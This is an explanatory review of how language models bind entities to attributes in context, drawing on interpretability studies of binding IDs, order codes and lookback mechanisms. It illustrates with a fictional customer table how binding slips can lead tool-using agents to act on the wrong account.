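# Entity and attribute binding failures in language models and their risks for tool use

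## What is binding, and what counts as a binding error?

Binding is the representation of which attribute belongs to which entity. The term comes from psychology and neuroscience, where it refers to the brain's task of joining features such as a colour and a shape. In language model research, it refers to pairing entities with attributes that the text has just introduced. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that a model has to do this whenever it reasons about two or more objects of the same kind. In their example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. A model that represents the two people and the two cities, but not who lives where, cannot answer where Bob lives.

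Binding matters in practice once a model can act. Suppose a shop gives a model the list below and a tool that pays refunds, and an employee types "Refund Alex Moreno."

| Customer | Account number | E-mail address | Refund due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Moreno | 40718 | moreno@mail.example | $35 |
| Priya Nair | 62951 | pnair@mail.example | $120 |
| Tom Becker | 51864 | tbecker@mail.example | $18 |
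| Dana Osei | 33097 | osei@mail.example | $64 |
| Lena Fischer | 77203 | lfischer@mail.example | $250 |
| Alex Whitfield | 40781 | whitfield@mail.example | $90 |
| Marcus Hale | 28415 | mhale@mail.example | $42 |
| Ruth Adeyemi | 93370 | adeyemi@mail.example | $75 |

Each customer is an entity, and the account number, the address and the sum are that customer's attributes. The model needs 40718 and 35. Both are in the text, and the only difficulty is that seven other account numbers are there too. The account number is the purest case of binding because nothing in 40718 links it to Moreno, whereas a model could match an e-mail address to its owner by spelling. Eight account numbers can be matched to eight names in 8! = 40,320 ways. If all of these are equally likely, a system that knows every name and every number still needs log₂ 40,320 ≈ 15.3 bits of information to specify the binding.

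Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, turn this intuition into a definition, though they work on vision models. Let F record which features are present in a scene, O which objects (that is, which combinations of features), and Z the network's internal representation. The information that Z carries about the objects, over and above what it carries about the features, is

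I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z).

In the shop example, F would be the set of names and numbers, and O would be the set of actual pairs. A representation that captured only the names and numbers, without their pairings, would score zero.

### Where the pairing sits, and how researchers look for it

During training, a network stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. The customer list did not exist during training, and processing it does not change the weights, so they cannot hold the fact that Moreno's account is 40718 the way they can hold the fact that Paris is the capital of France. As Feng and Steinhardt note, the pairing must be in the activations, the temporary values the network computes for this particular text.

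That was a serious obstacle in older networks. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) attributes it to routing. The architecture and weights largely determine where information flows, and both are fixed after training, so the network has little freedom to combine pieces of information as a new context demands. The transformer, the design behind current language models, loosens this constraint. It splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols (40718 may well become more than one). For each token it keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention then moves information between tokens. Each layer uses the vectors to compute how much each token should draw from the ones before it, so the routing changes with the text even though the weights are fixed. Griffiths, Lake and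 colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, liken this to memory addressing in a conventional computer, because information at one position can direct attention to another.

When a language model processes a token, it can use only that token and the text before it. The request about Moreno comes after Moreno's account number, so the model processes the number without knowing it will be needed. Until the request arrives, the vectors have to preserve some information about which number goes with which name, even if only the order of the rows.

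Researchers can look for that trace with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from the model's internal vectors. Huang and colleagues show that a probe's average error (its cross-entropy loss) can never fall below the true uncertainty about the objects given the representation, so a poor score may only mean that the probe is weak. Results also depend on which vectors researchers probe. In Huang and colleagues' vision models, the single vector that summarises an image held less than half of the binding information, while the full set of vectors for the parts of the image held nearly all of it. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it.

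An interchange intervention tests use. Feng and Steinhardt's procedure, carried over to the shop, goes like this:

1. Run the model on the list.
2. Run it again on a second list in which Moreno's number is 73305.
3. Go back to the first run and replace the vectors at Moreno's account number with those from the second run, holding the vectors at all other tokens of the list at their old values.
4. Ask for Moreno's account number.

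If the answer changes to 73305, it depends on a value that those vectors carry. If the answer stays the same, those vectors play no causal part in it. Step 3 holds the other vectors fixed because the change would otherwise affect the vectors of later tokens, making it unclear which vectors changed the answer. Feng and Steinhardt's main experiments used names and countries of one token each, a simpler case than a five-digit number.

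### Four ways to get the account number wrong

A tool call is model output in a fixed form that gives the name of a tool and its arguments. The right call here is `issue_refund(account_number="40718", amount=35)`. The tool's developer declares a schema that lists the arguments and the form each must take, such as a string of five digits for `account_number` and a positive number for `amount`. Software can then check every call against the schema before running it.

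Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, represent an executed action as a triple of the tool, the entities the agent has chosen, and the remaining arguments. They can therefore score the tool and the entity separately, and they define an "entity binding failure" as a call with the right tool but the wrong entity. This definition covers more than binding in Feng and Steinhardt's sense because it concerns only the outcome, which several different errors can produce. A plainer name for that outcome is a wrong-target action.

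| Error | What happens | Account number in the call | Schema check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval error | The list states Moreno's number, but the model returns one that belongs to another customer | 62951 | passes |
| Reference error | Staff write "Refund Alex" and mean Moreno; the model takes the phrase to mean Whitfield | 40781 | passes |
| Fabricated value | The model produces a number that appears nowhere in the context and does not follow from it | 46620 | passes |
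| Wrong format | The argument does not have the declared form | "Alex Moreno" | fails |

The schema requires five digits, so it accepts Nair's number, Whitfield's number and the invented number, 46620. A developer could tighten it by listing the eight permitted numbers. The schema would then reject 46620 but still accept the other two, which are valid account numbers that belong to the wrong people.

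Retrieval errors can also supply the wrong value for the right record. If the model gets the account right but puts Nair's $120 in the amount field, the right person receives the wrong sum. With reference errors, the conversation sometimes settles which Alex the staff member means, so the model can be wrong by choosing the other one. When the conversation does not settle it, Suresh Babu and Indukuri treat any concrete action as unsafe, because the agent has guessed a target that the user never uniquely specified. Even a correct guess counts against the agent, which seems right because the next guess may be wrong.

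Only the retrieval error could be a failure of binding proper, and even then the term describes only the model's output. The model may never have tied 40718 to Moreno, or it may have tied them together correctly and then fetched from the wrong row. It could also have favoured a number for a reason unrelated to the pairing, such as its place at the end of the list.

Different errors can produce the same log entry. Suppose a staff member who has just been discussing Moreno's complaint writes "Refund Alex," and the log records a call on account 40781, which is Whitfield's. The model may have taken "Alex" to mean Whitfield and looked up his number correctly. It may have understood that "Alex" meant Moreno but retrieved Whitfield's number. Or it may have swapped the last two digits of Moreno's number, 40718, a slip that would usually produce a fabricated value but here produced a real account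 number.

The amount is a weak clue to the cause. Whitfield's account with Whitfield's $90 suggests that the model misidentified the customer, while his account with Moreno's $35 suggests an error in only one field. But a model that identified the right customer could also produce a consistent pair by looking up both fields in the wrong row. Often the log contains the call but not the list the model was working from. An invented account number then looks like any other wrong one, and it may even belong to a real customer elsewhere in the database. Telling the causes apart requires the full context, controlled variations of it, or access to the model's internal state.

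### The older problem

Psychologists found the same problem in people. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that vision registers colours, orientations and other features in parallel, and that focused attention is the "glue" that joins them into objects. (This is attention in the everyday sense, which has little in common with the transformer operation of the same name.) When subjects had to find a letter by its combination of colour and shape, each extra item on the card added about 60 milliseconds to the search. When a single feature was enough and the target was present, each extra item added about 3 milliseconds. The theory also predicts that without focused attention, features may be combined wrongly, so that someone shown a red X and a green O reports a green X. Treisman called these errors illusory conjunctions.

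The evidence for illusory conjunctions depended on a distinction close to the one between retrieval errors and fabricated values. As Henderson and McClelland describe in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (2020), Treisman and Schmidt (1982) counted a conjunction error when someone reported a feature of another item on display, and a feature error when the reported feature had not been on display at all. Treisman and Schmidt took a surplus of conjunction errors over feature errors as evidence that binding had failed. Navon and Ehrlich, in *Illusory conjunctions* (1995), found the same surplus whether or not a second task occupied the subjects' attention, and argued that it follows from the nature of the two kinds of error and implies nothing about how features are joined. Henderson and McClelland explicitly correct for guessing. In their experiment, with four possible colours and two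 on the screen, a person who merely guesses will name the other letter's colour a quarter of the time and an absent colour half the time. The same caution applies to tool calls. If an agent's wrong account numbers mostly belong to other customers on the list, that does not yet show a binding failure, since the listed numbers are the ones most readily available to copy.

The dispute over whether neural networks can represent structure at all began in 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that human thought is systematic. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They held that systems that manipulate symbols have this property automatically, and that the networks of the day did not. One of their examples illustrates the binding problem. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates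 Sally" as a set of active features: John as agent, Bill as agent, loves, hates, Mary as patient, Sally as patient. The same set also represents "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary." Adding a separate feature for every combination, such as "agent of loving Mary", would distinguish the two, but the network would then need on the order of as many features as there are sentences in the language.

The general dispute continues. Griffiths and colleagues think that large language models have undermined the case against networks, although they list binding objects to properties among the things that models handling images still get wrong. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, reply that the challenge was to explain why a mind that can form one of these thoughts can always form the other, and that good behaviour alone does not answer it.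 They also retested a transformer that other researchers had offered as an answer, and found it unsystematic even on many problems of the kind it had trained on. An agent that pays refunds needs correct behaviour more than an explanation of it, but without an explanation, correct calls for seven customers do not guarantee a correct call for the eighth.

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990), which began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn, gives a method for the narrower problem of keeping pairs apart. Adding the vectors for Moreno, Whitfield, 40718 and 40781 loses the pairing, because a sum is the same in any order. Smolensky instead multiplies before adding. Each value, or filler, has a vector f, and each role it can fill has a vector r. Their tensor product f ⊗ r is the grid of every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r.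 The sum of these products over all the pairs, Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ, represents the whole structure.

Let the account numbers be fillers and the customers roles. To read out Moreno's number, one multiplies the sum by Moreno's role vector. If the role vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, his number comes back exactly. If they overlap, what comes back is

fⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (rᵢ · rⱼ) fᵢ,

his number plus a share of everyone else's. With an overlap of 0.3 between the two Alexes, three tenths of Whitfield's number leaks into the answer, so similar roles mean more confusion.

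The scheme also depends on choosing the right roles. In Smolensky's example, the roles are "first position" and "second position," and adding the strings ax and by gives the same total as adding ay and bx. In the shop, generic roles such as "name" and "account number" would fail for the same reason, as does Fodor and Pylyshyn's feature "John as agent." Each role has to belong to one particular customer. Nobody designed transformers to form tensor products of this kind, so experiments have to determine what serves as such a role inside them. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds the same abstract tag, called a binding ID, to the vectors of an entity and its attribute.

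## How does a model mark which attribute belongs to which entity?

In Feng and Steinhardt's account, binding IDs work much like row numbers. The first entity and its attribute both carry tag 0, the next pair carries tag 1, and so on. The tag doesn't depend on what the entity or attribute is. To answer a question about an entity, the model looks for the attribute with the matching tag.

When a list gives the name before the account number, the model can't store the number at the name's own token, because the number has not come up yet. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) tested this limit in Pythia-1.4B and 6.9B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B, using lists in which each entity stands just before an obligation assigned to it. A classifier given the vector at the entity's token identified the entity every time, but it identified the obligation in only 1.7% to 5.4% of cases, where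 guessing would give 4%. The vectors at a name such as "Moreno" can still contain something that the vectors at its account number, 40718, will later match.

### Two predictions

Feng and Steinhardt tested their idea mainly on CAPITALS, a task made up of texts like the one about Alice and Bob. To name the city where one of them lives, the model must learn from the text which country is paired with that person, but it already knows from training that the capital of Thailand is Bangkok. Unless noted otherwise, the results below come from LLaMA-30B, an open-weight model from 2023, with two pairs per text.

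Feng and Steinhardt's first prediction, factorizability, is that the vectors at an attribute contain only two things that affect the answer, the attribute and its tag. Replacing those vectors with vectors from the same place in another text should then change only one fact. As predicted, when they replaced the vectors at the first country, the model gave the new country's capital for the first person and the old answer for the second. When they also replaced the vectors at the first person's name, the model matched the new name with the new country. For the old name, which no longer matched anything, the model spread its probability about evenly over the possible answers.

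The vectors at the token right after a name also held binding information, so Feng and Steinhardt had to replace those as well as the vectors at the name itself. In a variant where each attribute was a one-sentence biography, replacing the vectors at only its first token did not carry the attribute over. An account number that the model splits into several tokens may behave more like the biography than like "France".

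The second prediction is position independence, meaning that the model should match tags wherever the tagged items appear in the text. This can be tested in the LLaMA and Pythia models because they use rotary position embedding. At every layer, attention rotates the vectors it compares by an angle that depends on position, and the token's position is not written into its residual stream. Researchers can therefore change the position attention uses for a vector without changing the vector itself. Feng and Steinhardt did this to gradually move the two names past each other, and then the two countries. If position had encoded the pairing, the answers should have switched. Moving the names hardly changed the answers. Moving the countries had a small, gradual effect, making a country more probable as it moved later in the text, no matter whom the question was about.

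Feng and Steinhardt treat that trend as a bias and correct for it. For each question, they compare only the attributes in the text, and they subtract each attribute's median log-probability over all the questions from its log-probability for that question. This is reasonable for finding out what the vectors contain. But an agent filling in a tool call has no such correction, so a preference for later items would remain in its output. The measure also cannot detect fabricated values, because it chooses only among attributes in the text.

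### Swapping the tags

Both predictions could hold for many kinds of tag. Feng and Steinhardt's more specific proposal is that the tag is itself a vector, which the model simply adds:

attribute vector = f(a) + b(k)

Here f(a) represents the attribute a, and b(k) is the tag for the k-th pair. Entity vectors have the same form, with their own f and b. The entity and attribute tags for the k-th pair can be different vectors, as long as the model can match them.

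A transformer can use addition to mark which attribute belongs to which entity because it keeps a separate residual stream for every token. It adds b(0) only at the first country's token, so it doesn't have to recover the pairs from a single sum of all the vectors, where Smolensky argued the pairing is lost.

Nobody can observe b(0) directly, because the model's vectors always contain it mixed with content, but the difference between two tags is easier to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the vectors of second attributes over 500 samples and subtracted the average for first attributes. The content, in this case countries, averages out, which leaves Δ = b(1) − b(0).

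With Δ in hand, they could exchange the tags and leave the content alone. Take the text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand:

1. France's vector is f(France) + b(0). Adding Δ turns it into f(France) + b(1).
2. Thailand's vector is f(Thailand) + b(1). Subtracting Δ turns it into f(Thailand) + b(0).
3. Alice still has entity tag 0, which now matches Thailand, so the model should place her in Bangkok.
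4. Exchanging the entity tags as well gives Alice tag 1, which matches France, so the answer should return to Paris.

The table shows accuracy measured against the original text. The last column shows accuracy when each edit is repeated using vectors of the same length that point in random directions.

| Tags exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person | Same edit with random vectors |
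|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | – |
| Attributes only | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
| Entities only | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 and 1.00 |

A model that picked between the two cities at random would score about 0.5. A score near zero means the model gave the other person's city almost every time. I think the bottom row is the hardest to explain any other way, because two edits that each reverse the answers cancel when combined.

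A text with two pairs allows only one wrong answer, so Feng and Steinhardt also tested texts with three pairs, moving every tag to the next pair. On most tasks, the answers shifted as predicted.

The model also uses the edited pairing in later reasoning. In a harder version of the task, on LLaMA-65B, the question adds that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on, and asks which colour Elizabeth likes. Accuracy was 0.73 and 0.79 for the two people, and swapping the attribute tags lowered it to 0.25 and 0.28. This suggests that if an agent made a wrong pairing, the steps that followed from it would still be coherent and so would not reveal the error.

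In another variant, two people share a first name, like the shop's two Alexes. The text mentions a Carol from Italy and a Carol from Japan, each with a hobby. The model told them apart perfectly, and swapping their tags completely reversed its answers, so two people with the same first name can have different tags.

### How general the tags are

Tags can be more or less distinct. When Feng and Steinhardt gave both pairs the same tag in LLaMA-13B, accuracy fell to chance. They then added new tags, made from weighted sums of measured tag differences, and moved one across a grid while keeping the other fixed. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two tags were close together and was consistently high when they were far apart, even for combinations with negative weights that the model would not normally produce. Valid tags therefore seem to fill a continuous region, the binding subspace, in which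 the distance between tags determines how well the model can tell two pairs apart. The overlapping roles in Smolensky's scheme are similar.

The tags also carry over between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags from three-pair CAPITALS texts and inserted tag differences measured on other texts. Accuracy was 0.88 with the task's own tags, 0.80 with tags from texts about who likes which food, and 0.71 with tags from texts about coloured shapes. Tags from the biographies gave only 0.47, though random vectors gave 0.31, about chance. Tags from a task that names both people first and both countries afterwards, joined by "respectively", gave 0.87, so a tag does not depend on the entity and attribute sharing a clause.

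Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, and their edits worked more reliably in larger models. This trend is encouraging for interpreting even larger models, but it covers only two model families from 2023.

Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception, which they call direct binding. In a multiple-choice task, Tulu-13B, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, had to classify film reviews using options listed beforehand, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". A second text swapped the letters. Copying the vectors from the end of each option line in the second text was almost enough to reverse the model's choice, although the tokens there were identical in both texts. If the model had relied on binding IDs, this should have had no effect, because "Negative" and "Positive" appeared in the same order in both texts. The copied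 vectors must therefore have held the letter itself.

Direct binding is possible here because the letter comes before the option, so the option's vectors can encode the letter. A customer list that puts the name before the account number also allows direct binding. One would have to test which method a model uses for a particular table or record format.

### The tag as an order number

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that much of a tag is the item's place in the list. They gave Llama2-7B texts with seven object-box pairs, beginning "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and asked what one of the boxes contains. They collected the vectors at the box's letter in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In middle layers, one direction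 ordered the boxes by their position in the text, regardless of their letters.

They then pushed the vector for the first box along that direction in equal steps. In one text the right answer was coffee, and the next items were stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. Six successively larger pushes changed the answer to stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. Map appeared twice and coat was skipped because each place in the list covers a range along the direction, and equal steps can land twice in one range or miss the next. Dai and colleagues found similar behaviour in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Float-7B, a model fine-tuned on code. A small shift in this direction therefore makes the model answer with a real value from a nearby row. In the shop, that would be a valid account number belonging to someone else.

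This is consistent with position independence, because order in the list is different from position in the text. A long greeting inserted above the customer list moves every token in the list down, but Moreno is still first. Dai and colleagues tested this by putting filler such as "I will find out that" before the list. A vector's position along the order direction correlated strongly with the item's rank and hardly at all with the length of the filler. Feng and Steinhardt changed apparent positions only after the model had computed the vectors, so any order number was already in the vectors and moved with them.

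Matching order numbers cannot by themselves establish that an account belongs to a customer. Dai and colleagues rewrote their texts so that nothing connected the items (an apple is here, and somewhere else there is Box E), and the items' order numbers lined up almost as well as before. The model apparently numbers things whether or not the text relates them. The study also edited only the vectors in the question, so it shows how a question comes to point at a row, but not how the row got its number.

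Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, pins down what the model counts. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear," Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. When the question was about someone in Carol's position, the vector at the end of the prompt lay closer to the typical vector for the second fact than to the one for the third in 99.2% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B and 96.2% in both Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. These models count facts. Zhou describes the vector after a question as

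h = c + a(p) + error,

where c depends on the text, and a(p) is an address for the p-th fact that is the same in every text.

If addresses are shared across lists, the difference between two of them, measured on some lists, should redirect a question about a new list. In lists of four facts, this difference led Qwen to the intended fact 84.1% of the time, Gemma 53.9% and Llama 36.2%, while random directions did so at most 0.01% of the time. Using the difference from the new list itself worked over 90% of the time in all three models, so the shared part is far from the whole address in Gemma and Llama. In short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences, the shared address worked less often, at 44.5%, 42.4% and 14.0% respectively. This mechanism therefore probably works better on a clean table than on an e-mail thread.

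Zhou also measured the distances between these addresses. In lists of up to eight facts, the addresses form a sequence with shrinking gaps, so the first is set apart and later ones are close together. Edits reached a fact more reliably the farther its address was from its neighbours, which fits what Feng and Steinhardt saw when they moved two tags close together.

Feng and Steinhardt had guessed that certain attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute their own pattern of attention, compare the tags. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, examined such heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. A head computes a "query" vector for the token being processed and a "key" vector for each token it might draw from, and the better a key matches the query, the more attention that key's token gets. In texts with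 nine pairs of objects and boxes, Lee and colleagues found that query and key matched by order in two or three dimensions and by the object's identity in another nine or ten. Swapping two boxes' keys in either set of dimensions moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping them in both sets moved most of it.

The guess was roughly right, but order is only part of what the heads compare. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from models' behaviour. Order is enough to explain retrieval with two or three groups but not in longer lists, where models also find an item by the word paired with it or by a direct pointer to the item.

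### Rows and columns

A row number cannot distinguish Moreno's account number from his refund, since both belong to the same customer. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies how Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B handle texts that give each entity more than one attribute. One text describes where Sean comes from and where he lives now, then does the same for Jose. The paper labels each attribute with two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation, both in order of introduction. Jose's current city is therefore labelled entity 2, relation 2.

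They then used partial least squares regression, which finds the few directions in a set of vectors that best predict given labels. In layer 15, about halfway through the model, two to five directions predicted both numbers almost perfectly. The attributes formed a rough grid when plotted along the first two directions, with entities along one axis, relations along the other, and each attribute in its own cell.

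To test whether the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues moved attributes' vectors around the plane. The model favoured an attribute most while its vector stayed inside the original cell, and less the farther it moved from the centre. Disturbing vectors within the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, whereas disturbing them in random directions had little effect. When they raised the relation number in the question by one, the model shifted toward the attribute in the next column. In the shop, an error of that kind would select the right customer but the wrong field.

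These experiments deliberately used indirect questions, such as "Sean goes with Perm, so what goes with Jose?" If the question had been "Where does Jose live?", the model could have matched its wording against the text. A tool call names its fields, which makes it more like the direct question, so the grid may matter less for tool calls.

The relation number seems to follow the order in which a text introduces its relations, even when later sentences depart from that order. Dai and colleagues shuffled or removed attributes of the second and third entities, and directions fitted to the altered texts still predicted the numbers in the originals well (R² of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect). Meaning also plays a part, since attributes with similar relations, such as "works as" and "serves as", lay close together. If closeness causes confusion here as it does between binding IDs, a model should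 mix up a billing address and a shipping address more easily than an address and a sum of money, though this is a prediction and not a measured result.

It is less clear how far the grid generalises. Directions fitted to texts about one subject predicted the numbers in texts about another with mixed success. Prediction improved after the researchers shifted the vectors by the average difference between the two subjects. But they computed that shift separately for each cell, so it contains information about which cell a vector belongs to, and some improvement was inevitable. They could identify the signal in a collection of real documents when the samples resembled the texts used for fitting.

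### How binding emerges in training

None of these models has a built-in operation for binding, so they must learn it in training. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) tracks this learning in a small transformer with 37.8 million parameters, trained from scratch on 17-line programs. A program might contain b = 8, q = b and z = q among other assignments, and end with a query for the value of z. To answer 8, the model had to trace z back through q and b and ignore the other assignments. These chains were up to four assignments long.

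The model learned in three phases. In the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and got about 12% right. Its accuracy then climbed to 56% as it began answering with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut worked so often because long chains of assignments tended to start near the top. After many more steps, the model learned to trace the assignments, and its accuracy rose above 99%.

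When the answer was on line 1, the finished model still mostly used the shortcut, copying the answer straight to the end of the program in the earliest layers. It traced the chain only when the shortcut would fail. An accuracy test would not reveal this, because both procedures give the right answer. Wu and colleagues also found that the vector at an assigned value encoded the name of the variable on the left of the line. Swapping the part that encoded the name had the predicted effect in 87% of cases. This looks more like direct binding than an abstract tag, so even a model that binds almost perfectly may not use binding IDs.

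Zhou ran the order tests on a full-sized language model, OLMo-2-7B, using ten checkpoints saved at different points in training. After 5 billion training tokens, the model's vectors followed the name in the question. Switching the question from one person to another changed the vector in the same direction even when the two facts had traded places (a cosine of +0.98, where +1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). By 42 billion tokens, the direction reversed when the facts did (−0.61), as an order code requires. The model still answered only half the questions correctly at that point, so an order code can be present well before retrieval is reliable.

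Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked whether these mechanisms arise from the transformer's design or its training data. They trained small networks from scratch, including a transformer the size of GPT-2 Small, on sequences of the form "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". The training sequences used arbitrary tokens in new pairings instead of these words, so the networks could not memorise which attribute belonged to which entity.

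Their binding-ID intervention acts on the question. They averaged the final-token vectors over many questions about the first pair and over many about the second, then subtracted one average and added the other. If the network relies on a general tag, it should now give the other entity's attribute. They estimated the averages on half the entities and tested on the other half, so a successful change in the answer could not depend on the averages having included the tested name.

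The edit flipped 100% of answers with varied data, but 23% with a vocabulary of only five tokens and 44% when every token appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute. Business data resemble the last case, since a surname is never an account number, though language models also train on much other text, which may supply the missing variety.

A network can answer correctly even with a low flip rate. Li and Webb used a vocabulary of 100 and tied each training token to one role in a companion task, where networks had to continue a pattern such as ABA or ABB with new tokens. The networks scored near the ceiling on familiar material with a flip rate near zero, but failed when the researchers reversed the roles. Likewise, good results on familiar kinds of records would be weak evidence of how well a model handles unfamiliar kinds.

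Network architecture made no difference to the flip rate in the binding task, where a multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, also reached 100%. Li and Webb conclude that diverse data, not architecture, is the main driver. The experiment does not fully support that conclusion for binding. Every sequence had five tokens, so the first pair always occupied the same two positions, and a tag for "first pair" was indistinguishable from a tag for "first two positions". Customer lists vary in length and layout, so a network has to find the rows before it can number them.

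## How does a model look up the value it needs, and where does the lookup slip?

Even after the rows of a list are numbered, attention still has to retrieve Moreno's account number when a request about him arrives.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a general pattern for this, which they call a lookback:

1. The model forms a reference to an item, such as its order number.
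2. Attention copies the reference to a later token, where it sits beside information that may be useful later. This copy is the address, and the information beside it is the payload.
3. When a question comes up, attention copies the same reference to the end of the question. This copy is the pointer.
4. An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. The two match, so attention brings the payload forward.

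Prakash and colleagues traced this lookup in Llama-3-70B-Instruct using short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model has to state what one character believes a container holds. It does this with two lookbacks in a row. The first matches the character and the container and retrieves the order number of the drink. The second uses that number to fetch the drink itself.

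An interchange intervention shows the two stages. One story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the right answer is coffee. Another story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks. Its right answer is tea, which it mentions first. The researchers replaced the vector at the last token of the first story with the vector from the second, one layer at a time. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. In those layers, the vector must have carried something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the story it was reading.

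So the model carries a reference to a row for much of the computation before it retrieves the row's value. But these stories contained only two of everything, and Prakash and colleagues kept only examples that the model answered correctly. The length matters because every row in a list of two is at one end or the other.

### Three kinds of pointer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger examined longer lists, of up to 20 groups, in *Mixing Mechanisms*. Suppose the text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. The model could find the answer by three mechanisms:

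- The positional mechanism uses the group's place in the list. The pointer amounts to "fourth group".
- The lexical mechanism uses the item named in the question. The pointer is "Tim", and it matches the drink whose vector carries a copy of "Tim".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to "tea" itself.

A token can draw only on earlier tokens, which explains why the reflexive mechanism makes sense, even though it sounds circular for a model to find "tea" by pointing at "tea". In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can hold a copy of "Tim", so the model can find what Tim loves by looking for that copy. The question "Who loves tea?" is harder because "Tim" comes before "tea", so the vector at "Tim" cannot hold a copy of "tea".

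The model can copy a reference to "Tim" forward to "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, attention copies that reference from the earlier "tea" to the end of the prompt. The model then follows it back to "Tim".

In the shop's table, the name comes before the account number, so a model can look up Moreno's number lexically. If the number came first, the model would need the reflexive mechanism, which takes an extra lookup. Column order could therefore change how a model finds the same value.

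Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the additional lookup by blocking attention in Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. On questions that depend on the reflexive mechanism, accuracy fell to 6% when they blocked attention from the word in the question to its earlier occurrence and the token after that occurrence. On questions that the model can answer lexically, accuracy was still 90% when they blocked attention from the word in the question to every item in the list, at every layer. This matches the explanation's prediction that the lexical pointer needs only the word in the question.

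### Making the pointers disagree

In an ordinary prompt all three pointers lead to the same item, so we can't tell from a correct answer which one the model used. To find out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues paired the text above with a second one: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea." The second text ends by asking what Ann loves. They took the vector at the second text's last token, just before the layer where the model fetches the answer, and inserted it into the model's run on the first text.

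| What the new vector carries | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| "Second group" | jam |
| "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects the lookup | tea |

The answer "pie" doesn't show whether the vector contained the answer itself or only a pointer to it. To test this, the researchers changed the second text so that Ann loves cod, which the first text never mentions. The model did not answer "cod", but it did when they took the vector from one layer later. So the vector from the earlier layer held a pointer whose target was missing from the first text. In further tests of this kind, the model relied on position instead.

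The study tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. It used ten tasks, including one about musicians and their instruments and one about entries in a Python dictionary. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B were tested on all ten, and the other seven models on two. The main experiments used lists of 20 groups.

Position almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but explained only about 20% of answers in the middle. There, the model relied more on the lexical mechanism when the wanted item came last in its group, and on the reflexive mechanism when it came first. Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three pointers, but they clustered around the row that the positional pointer indicated and became rarer with distance from it. For example, when the positional pointer indicated row 10, the model often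 gave the item in row 9 or row 11.

Position gradually became less reliable for finding groups in the middle of the list as Gur-Arieh and colleagues lengthened it from 3 groups to 20. The results hardly changed when they padded the shorter lists to the same number of tokens as the longest, so the decline depends mainly on the number of groups. A probe could easily tell the vectors of the first and last groups apart by position, but those of the middle groups overlapped. Zhou's addresses, described above, were closer together toward the end of lists of up to eight facts. Both studies found that some positions become hard to distinguish, but their results differ on whether the last one does.

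The neighbouring answers arose when researchers deliberately made the pointers conflict, so they are not ordinary errors. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional pointer agree with either the lexical or the reflexive one, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave the item both pointed to. In a normal request all three pointers agree, so an imprecise positional pointer may do no harm.

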